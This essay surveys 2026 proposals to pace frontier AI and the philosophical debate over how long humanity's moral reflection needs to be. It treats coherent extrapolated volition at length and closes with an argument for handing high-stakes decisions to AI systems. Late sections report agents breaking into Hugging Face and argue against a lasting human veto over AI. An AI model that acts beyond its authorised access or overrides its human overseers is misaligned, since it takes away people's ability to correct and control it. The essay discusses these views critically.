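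On the ChinaTalk podcast's *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. The speakers also discussed how an eighteen-month pause would delay cancer cures. That delay is a state risk, because people die of cancer every year that a cure is late.

### A waiting period and a limit, November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set safety standards that rise with a model's capability, and impose a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The speed limit is the most original part. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes it as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful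 new model to develop a more advanced one.

Such a wait slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. If a company needs *d* days to develop each generation of models and must then wait *w* days, it can produce 365 ÷ (*d* + *w*) generations a year.

| Days to develop each generation | Generations a year with no wait | Generations a year with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 3.7 |

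The wait would allow only about four generations a year, however good AI becomes at building AI. But it would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a company could try to make many small improvements that each fall below the threshold. Lambert's doubt about measuring the frontier is relevant because the threshold depends on measuring capability.

Anthropic also acted on its own. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and began a trial in which, for 14 days, it would not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Anthropic had still released two new models that month, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, and had sold its shares to the public.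 The report adds that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may make a law more likely.

Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Representative Greg Casar said that slowing down wasn't enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Moral bioenhancement faces the same objection, but the objection is less serious for this plan because voters and courts can overrule a regulator more easily than they could undo a change to everyone's motives.

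In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported most of the principles but doubted that they would have much effect. Companies already test their models, and a careless company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law. He added that evaluators were not getting the full access Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property.

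OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how smart AI becomes "relative to people". The limits could be relaxed as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, the first of which would concern whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

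This proposal comes closer than the others to tying the growth of machines to the growth of people, but it needs a scale on which to compare them. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. But Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next word. Perplexity can therefore help to rank models, but it can't show how much smarter than people they are or whether people have become wiser.

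### What the time would be for

These proposals differ more in how much time they would gain than in how they would use it.

| Proposal | Time gained | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter | None yet, only the ability to slow down later | Security, oversight and emerging risks |
| Amodei in September | Perhaps a year or two | Research on alignment, and some public deliberation |
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks | Protecting and aligning the next model |
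| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days per major model | Studying each model before it helps to build another |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Until developers show adequate safeguards | Better monitoring, and a public decision about limits |
| Sacks's voluntary slowdown | Up to the companies | More reliable products, and a calmer debate about regulation |

Nearly all of the time would go into making machines safer, which would reduce the risk of each step but do little for the judgement, motives or restraint of the people who will use them. Amodei says that society needs time for public deliberation, and Altman wrote, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Neither explained how people would become better at making such decisions. Six weeks is also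 very short if the hardest questions need ten to thirty years of work that people can only do in sequence, a possibility that *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI research company Elicit, would rather speed up human understanding. In an October 2025 talk, published by Elicit as *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, he asked how our ability to understand and steer the world could grow faster than our ability to act on it and disrupt it. He thought there might be only six to twelve months between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them, so useful tools would have to exist before then.

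Some of his tools would "raise the floor" by helping everyone reason better. Software could add missing context to any claim people read online, or show how often a commentator's past claims had been true. Public tests could show which AI models flatter their users, or whether events a model rates as 70 per cent likely happen seven times out of ten. Other tools would "raise the ceiling" by doing better than any person can now. For example, an AI system could map the possible outcomes if California tried to secede, estimate how likely each one is, and show the evidence for each estimate.

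This proposal adds a list of products to the idea of differential intellectual progress, and people can start building them without anyone else's agreement. But most of the tools improve judgement about facts, and a general planning an invasion could use the scenario planner as easily as a diplomat trying to prevent one. The tool would reduce risk only if it helped the diplomat more. Tools for mediation and trusted agreements, which Stuhlmüller also wants, would more clearly reduce risk because they mainly help people who want to cooperate.

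Stuhlmüller thinks getting people to adopt the tools may matter even more than building them. It may also be harder, since participants in Cheng's experiments preferred the model that told them they were right.

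## How short could moral reflection be? The debate from 2018 to November 2026

The delays that AI companies discussed in 2026 ranged from six weeks to a year or two. Philosophers who wanted humanity to think before taking irreversible steps had once asked for 10,000 years or more. By November 2026, some people in the field thought months of reflection might be enough if AI did most of it. That depends largely on whether AI can speed up changes in people's values as much as it speeds up research.

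### Ten thousand years of debate

The Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill described the long reflection in two interviews in 2018. His premise was that confident people have often been badly wrong. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet defended slavery because it let some people live well. MacAskill thought we probably make mistakes just as serious. He therefore argued that before settling other star systems, humanity should reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero and then keep its options open while it works out what is valuable. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), he imagined "10 billion people, debating and working on these issues for 10,000 years". In the other interview, which MichaelA (2020) excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he suggested perhaps a million years.

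MacAskill thought humanity would lose very little from this delay. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001 per cent of the total. That is the same share as 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour career, which is less time than most people spend choosing a career.

He hoped that people with different values would come to agree on an aim. If they didn't, they could compromise by devoting part of the universe to art and ordinary flourishing and another part to pure bliss. AI systems could supply arguments and design new experiences, but he wanted people to make the judgements themselves, or to hand them over very gradually. He thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell clever machines to work out what is right and then do it.

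EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists other proposed lengths. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, the essayist Wei Dai thousands or millions, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), centuries or more. These are guesses about how long the reflection would take. Ord has calculated only how long humanity could wait, and he thinks losing an appreciable fraction of the future would take millions of years of delay.

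### Standing still without getting stuck

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argued that humanity can't begin a long reflection without first making the decisions it is supposed to reflect on. To end the risk of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government or a single dominant power, and either would be very hard to undo. MacAskill also imagined that people might have enhanced their intelligence by then, but whether to do so is one of the main questions they would want to think about first.

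Keeping the reflection going would be hard too. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and each would have to make sacrifices for people at least as distant from it as we are from the builders of the pyramids. Anyone who broke the agreement early might gain control of a galaxy. Even if the chance of somebody doing so were only 0.1 per cent each year, the agreement would almost certainly be broken within ten thousand years.

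| Length of the reflection | Chance that nobody breaks the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.9% |
| 100 years | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 37% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% |

An even chance of lasting 10,000 years requires a yearly risk of about one in 14,000. Stocker thought only authoritarian institutions could keep the risk that low.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argued that within a few decades, many small local choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. A world government that prevented all such changes for centuries would have to be far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world of philosophical discussion and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block the end for ever, causing the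 value lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent.

In a 2026 comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord called this a straw man. He said that he and MacAskill had proposed delaying only radical technologies and choices, such as building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or spreading through the galaxy, not banning all new ones. People would otherwise carry on with the messy, informal mixture of philosophy, politics and religion that has improved morality over thousands of years.

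This mostly answers Hanson, because a society that keeps changing is less likely to get stuck. It doesn't answer Stocker. For thousands of years, somebody would still have to stop every company and government from taking the forbidden steps, and deciding which steps to forbid is already a moral judgement.

Dai doubts that more time to think would be enough. In his view, people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, care a lot about status but rarely admit it, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. He therefore prefers to speak of a long self-correction, which might fail. Ord regards reflection and self-correction as parts of the same thing, but he and Dai disagree about the order. Ord would have humanity make itself safe first and reflect afterwards, while Dai thinks humanity can't be safe until it has corrected most of its flaws, because overconfidence might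 lead it to settle on a wrong answer early.

### What Fred would want

If a machine could predict where people's reflection would lead, they might not have to wait for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), fourteen years before MacAskill's interviews. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instruction but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

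He then applied the idea to all of humanity. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. A powerful AI system would predict these wishes and act where they agree. The strength of a wish would matter as well as how many people shared it, so a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent.

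Yudkowsky knew such predictions could go wrong. He used "spread" for cases where a person's future wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they conflict, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about the diamond at once. He might need years of education to accept some other conclusions, and might find the most distant ones incomprehensible.

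The greater the spread, muddle and distance, the more cautious the machine should be, especially about positive action. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the machine should stop safely instead of guessing.

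Yudkowsky had a stricter rule for people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should take it no further, because humans predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere with others for their own good. Yudkowsky's plan therefore requires a machine that predicts people far better than a friend can, without the urge to interfere.

### Which wiser self?

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith raised a problem that better prediction can't solve. He was sympathetic to the view that what is valuable for you is what an idealised version of you would value, but he argued that a person can be idealised in many ways and that none of them has special authority.

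Fred's case is easy because he already knows he wants a diamond. Most people's values are muddled, so the procedure needs a rule for which feelings count and which are mistakes. Carlsmith imagined a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing, but after reading it he would say it had opened his eyes, so somebody has to decide whether his ideal self reads it.

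Giving the ideal self all the facts doesn't help much. Carlsmith's own ideal self might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold so much information. It might want to fill the universe with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, and be able to explain the appeal to him only as something a bit like happiness. He would have no way to tell whether it had discovered something precious or gone mad.

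Someone could ask his ideal self which procedure to use, but he would already need a procedure to know which self is ideal. If he uses his present attitudes to choose one, he relies on the same confused attitudes he hoped to improve. Carlsmith concluded that people can treat the opinions of their hypothetical selves as advice and weigh some more heavily than others, but still have to decide for themselves what to value.

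This would matter less if every reasonable procedure led to the same values. MacAskill hoped for some convergence, but Stocker suspected that good values can be irreconcilable. Athens, for example, offered broad participation in politics, while Sparta demanded discipline and service, and no city could have had the best of both.

### From millennia to months

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of intellectual and technological progress in a decade, because developers can run many copies of an AI researcher at once and keep improving them.

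In 2020, Stocker had already considered whether a computer could carry out the long reflection. By one estimate, all human thought to date would take about 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. It could repeat all of that thought a million times a second and might finish the long reflection in days. Stocker argued that people would have to build the computer first, and could make irreversible mistakes in the meantime.

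By 2026 MacAskill was promoting viatopia, a state of the world in which humanity does not yet know what an excellent future would be but is well placed to reach one. In a passage quoted in *peterbarnett's Shortform*, he compares it to a good education, which keeps a teenager's options open, and to high ground, from which lost travellers can survey the land. Stefan Torges traced the idea's effect on the long reflection in *How long is the long reflection?*, which Forethought published on 5 November 2026. He quotes the claim, from an essay on viatopia, that with superintelligence reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time". According to a second essay, it could take thousands of years if people want to go through the whole process themselves, or just months if they defer to AI.

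Some estimates have shrunk, but Ord still thinks that thousands of years would be ideal. He says he was imagining reflection before superintelligence, and thinks MacAskill was too, whereas viatopia is a plan for after it.

If all intellectual work went ten times faster, fitting a century into a decade, a 10,000-year reflection would still take 1,000 years. To finish in six months, it would have to go 20,000 times faster. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought, suggests a the possibility of a speedup between these two in *For A Deep Reflection* (2026). He writes that people with AI might at some point make much more progress in a few years than people alone could in 1,000. He wants them to do so before they settle space, because if people had settled it a few hundred years ago, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and if they settled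 it today, they might spread factory farming.

A reader replied that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people check them against experience. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, a chain of 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistake, even if an AI system completes it in a second.

### Learning and becoming

Torges thinks the shorter estimates confuse two activities. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about facts, and AI can speed it up enormously. People would take longer than the machines to understand the new knowledge, but they could defer to systems that kept proving right, as most of us already defer to experts.

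Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. Torges imagines an AI system that scans his brain, runs vast numbers of simulations and tells him where his reflection would end. It might report that he would come to value a particular crystalline structure above everything else, see the world as perfect and stop wanting to change it, give up his thirst for revenge, or recognise a moral duty to replace everything he loves with supercomputers full of blissful minds. After hearing any of these reports, he would know the outcome but still value what he valued before, and only going through the reflection himself could change that.

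A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a reflection would take *L* years of learning and *B* years of becoming, and AI makes only the learning *s* times faster, the whole takes

*L* ÷ *s* + *B*

The table applies this to a reflection that would have taken 10,000 years.

| Speed of learning | If all of it is learning | If 1% of it is becoming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1,000 years | 1,090 years |
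| 1,000 times faster | 10 years | 110 years |
| 20,000 times faster | 6 months | 100.5 years |

Even if becoming is only a small share of moral reflection, it soon limits how fast the reflection can go. Nobody knows the real share, but Torges thinks becoming is the main purpose of the long reflection, which suggests the share is more than 1 per cent.

He allows one exception. Learning would be enough if moral realism were true, meaning that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks of them, and if anyone who grasped a moral fact automatically felt an overwhelming motivation to act on it. On any weaker view, moral reflection still involves some becoming as well as learning.

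The party guest who knows he is unfit to drive and doesn't care looks like a counterexample to automatic motivation. A defender could say that he doesn't truly grasp how wrong it is. But if truly grasping a moral fact includes caring about it, an AI system can't make him grasp it just by telling him. The exception may therefore save less time than it seems.

### The builder's will

Suppose a 60-year-old builder plans to leave £300,000 to his daughter. An AI system he has good reason to trust simulates twenty more years of his reading and thinking, and reports that he would then leave the money to a charity that reduces the suffering of farmed fish.

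He can learn some of this quickly. He can ask whether fish feel pain, how many live on farms and whether the charity achieves anything. Even if he accepts all the answers, he still loves his daughter and feels little for fish. The report describes an old man he might become. Another simulation, in which he spends the twenty years looking after his grandchildren, might end with the money going to his daughter, and the AI system can't tell him which old man's choice to follow.

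Now suppose it instead predicts, "You will leave the money to the charity." Torges argues that such a prediction can't help the builder decide, because hearing it may change what he does. If *f*(*p*) is what he does after hearing prediction *p*, the prediction comes true only when *f*(*p*) = *p*.

| How the builder reacts | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|
| He chooses his daughter whatever he hears | Only "your daughter" |
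| He does the opposite of what he hears | None |
| He goes along with whatever he hears | Both |

In the first row, the prediction makes no difference. In the second, the system can't announce a true prediction of his choice. In the third, the system makes the choice for him by picking which prediction to announce. Just one prediction may also come true, but only because he hears it, and in that case too he hasn't reflected.

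Torges is right that no forecast can decide for the builder, but he is too quick to conclude that forecasts can't help him decide sooner. A mathematician who learns that a theorem is true still has to prove it, but she can stop looking for counterexamples. If the builder learns from the system that almost every simulated version of him who visited a fish farm changed his mind, he can visit one this week instead of in fifteen years. The visit might not change his mind, but he would have tried the most promising option first.

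Yudkowsky's caution is also useful here. A warning that the builder would bitterly regret disinheriting his daughter deserves more weight than an instruction to give to fish. The builder can rewrite his will every year until he dies, but humanity can't recall a fleet of self-replicating spacecraft, so it has more reason to finish reflecting before it acts.

### Could becoming go faster?

Torges says that becoming takes engagement, experience and practice, which run "on the timescale of a human life". He compares it to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that teaches people something they couldn't have known beforehand and may also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is having a child, but a first child can change parents' priorities within weeks. An experience may be necessary without being long, so Torges's claim about time is weaker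 than his claim that telling people isn't enough.

Simulated experience might therefore help. In 2018 Fernanda Herrera and colleagues at Stanford gave people a short virtual-reality experience of losing their home. Afterwards 82 per cent signed a petition for affordable housing, compared with 67 per cent of those who had read a story and imagined the same events. Signing a petition takes little effort, so this shows a small change at most. A simulation's designer also chooses what to leave out. One designer could show the builder the worst day on a fish farm, and another could show him his daughter losing her house because she had no inheritance.

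If people could one day run their minds on computers, they might live through twenty years in an afternoon. This would meet Torges's requirement in a way that a report can't, because they would have gone through the whole process themselves. But he doubts that whoever came out of the simulation would be the same person. Even if they were, everyone who had stayed behind would find them a stranger and face the builder's problem again.

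Longer lives would let more people finish their moral reflection, but wouldn't shorten it. They might even slow a society's moral growth, since adults seldom make lasting changes to their moral opinions and much moral change comes from younger people replacing older ones.

Better mentors are the most realistic possibility, and Torges accepts that an AI system could be a mentor, coach, friend or artist. Good teaching can already improve moral judgement within a term, though the effect on conduct is probably small. A mentor can also corrupt someone, and people can't rely on how they feel afterwards to tell whether they have been improved or corrupted. The reader of Carlsmith's novel has the same problem. Torges thinks people will have to judge a mentor by its methods and by the quality of the relationship. Checks on openness, reasons, refusal and reversibility are meant to help them do this.

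Some moral growth could probably take months or years instead of decades, but only for people who want to change. A builder who refuses to visit the fish farm, for example, would change no faster than before.

### Handing over the decision

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that humanity should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that study moral philosophy and change their values when they find good reasons to. If such a system told people that the suffering of wild animals matters enormously, he thinks most of them would ignore it, just as many people who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. Better advice wouldn't solve this problem, so he wants the AI to make the decision.

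He gives three reasons to expect AI to decide better. Developers can aim for compassion and honesty, whereas evolution had no moral aim. AI systems could become much more intelligent than people, and they could keep up with events that move too fast for human committees.

Adelstein also thinks that small moral mistakes could waste nearly all of the future's value. Suppose someone can create a trillion people whose lives are each worth 1 unit of welfare. Totalists, who add up all welfare, would count this as a trillion units of good. Critical-level theorists subtract a threshold from each new life's welfare, so with a threshold of 10 they would count the same people as 9 trillion units of harm. Adelstein guesses that a good compromise between moral theories would achieve less than a tenth of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steers would achieve less than a tenth of that.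 Much of the urgency of his argument comes from these guesses.

He sets six conditions for a handoff.

| Condition | What people should look for first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly scheming |
| Philosophical aptitude | Interest in moral truth, and some views that people don't already hold |
| No lock-in | Willingness to go on revising their values |
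| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority before they take over most decisions |
| Testing | Success at smaller tasks, such as running a company, then a period of deciding together with people |

Adelstein admits that current models aren't coherent enough. He also wrote in June that AI systems are already nicer and friendlier than people. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. His conditions would rule out a handoff to those agents, which is a good reason to give the conditions more weight than his praise of AI systems.

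The most obvious objection to a handoff is that it would take away people's vote. Adelstein replies that nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more minds. He suggests giving digital minds political rights, and perhaps leaving people in control of the solar system while AI decides what to do with the rest of the universe. But anyone who could copy a digital voter a billion times could win any election. People would have to write rules about copying before a fair system could give out votes.

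He suggests handing over power only if the leading companies' AI systems agree on a plan, to prevent one company from seizing power through its own AI. He also worries about lock-in and says an early handoff should include a legal way for people to take power back. These precautions are sensible, but systems that learned from much the same text might agree on the same mistake.

Adelstein disagrees most directly with Torges about strange values. He gives the example of a drink that you would refuse if you knew it was poisoned. You have a reason not to drink it even before you find out. In the same way, he argues, if a wiser version of you would value something, you already have a reason to value it.

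The example works because the drinker already wants to live, which makes it the same as Fred's case, whereas the builder doesn't already want to help fish. Adelstein can reply that if there are objective moral facts, the builder ought to care about fish whatever he wants now. That may be true, but the builder would still need to find out whether such facts exist and which AI system knows them. Torges makes the same point about the handoff itself. People would have to choose between a system that follows their present values, one that follows the values they would have after reflection, and one that follows the moral facts even if people hate those facts, and no system can make that choice for them.

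Adelstein also rejects a permanent partnership in which people keep a veto. He says that letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. But Carlsen's skill, like AlphaGo's, can be judged by wins, while people would have to recognise superhuman moral philosophy by some other means.

Moorhouse pressed Adelstein on this in a podcast published by Forethought. He doubted that AI systems could reliably improve by evaluating their own philosophy, and they discussed whether people could tell if an AI system was better at philosophy than they are. One test Adelstein proposed is to ask professional philosophers whether the systems are better than the best humans. If the philosophers reject every system whose conclusions seem too strange to them, the systems they approve will tend to share their mistakes.
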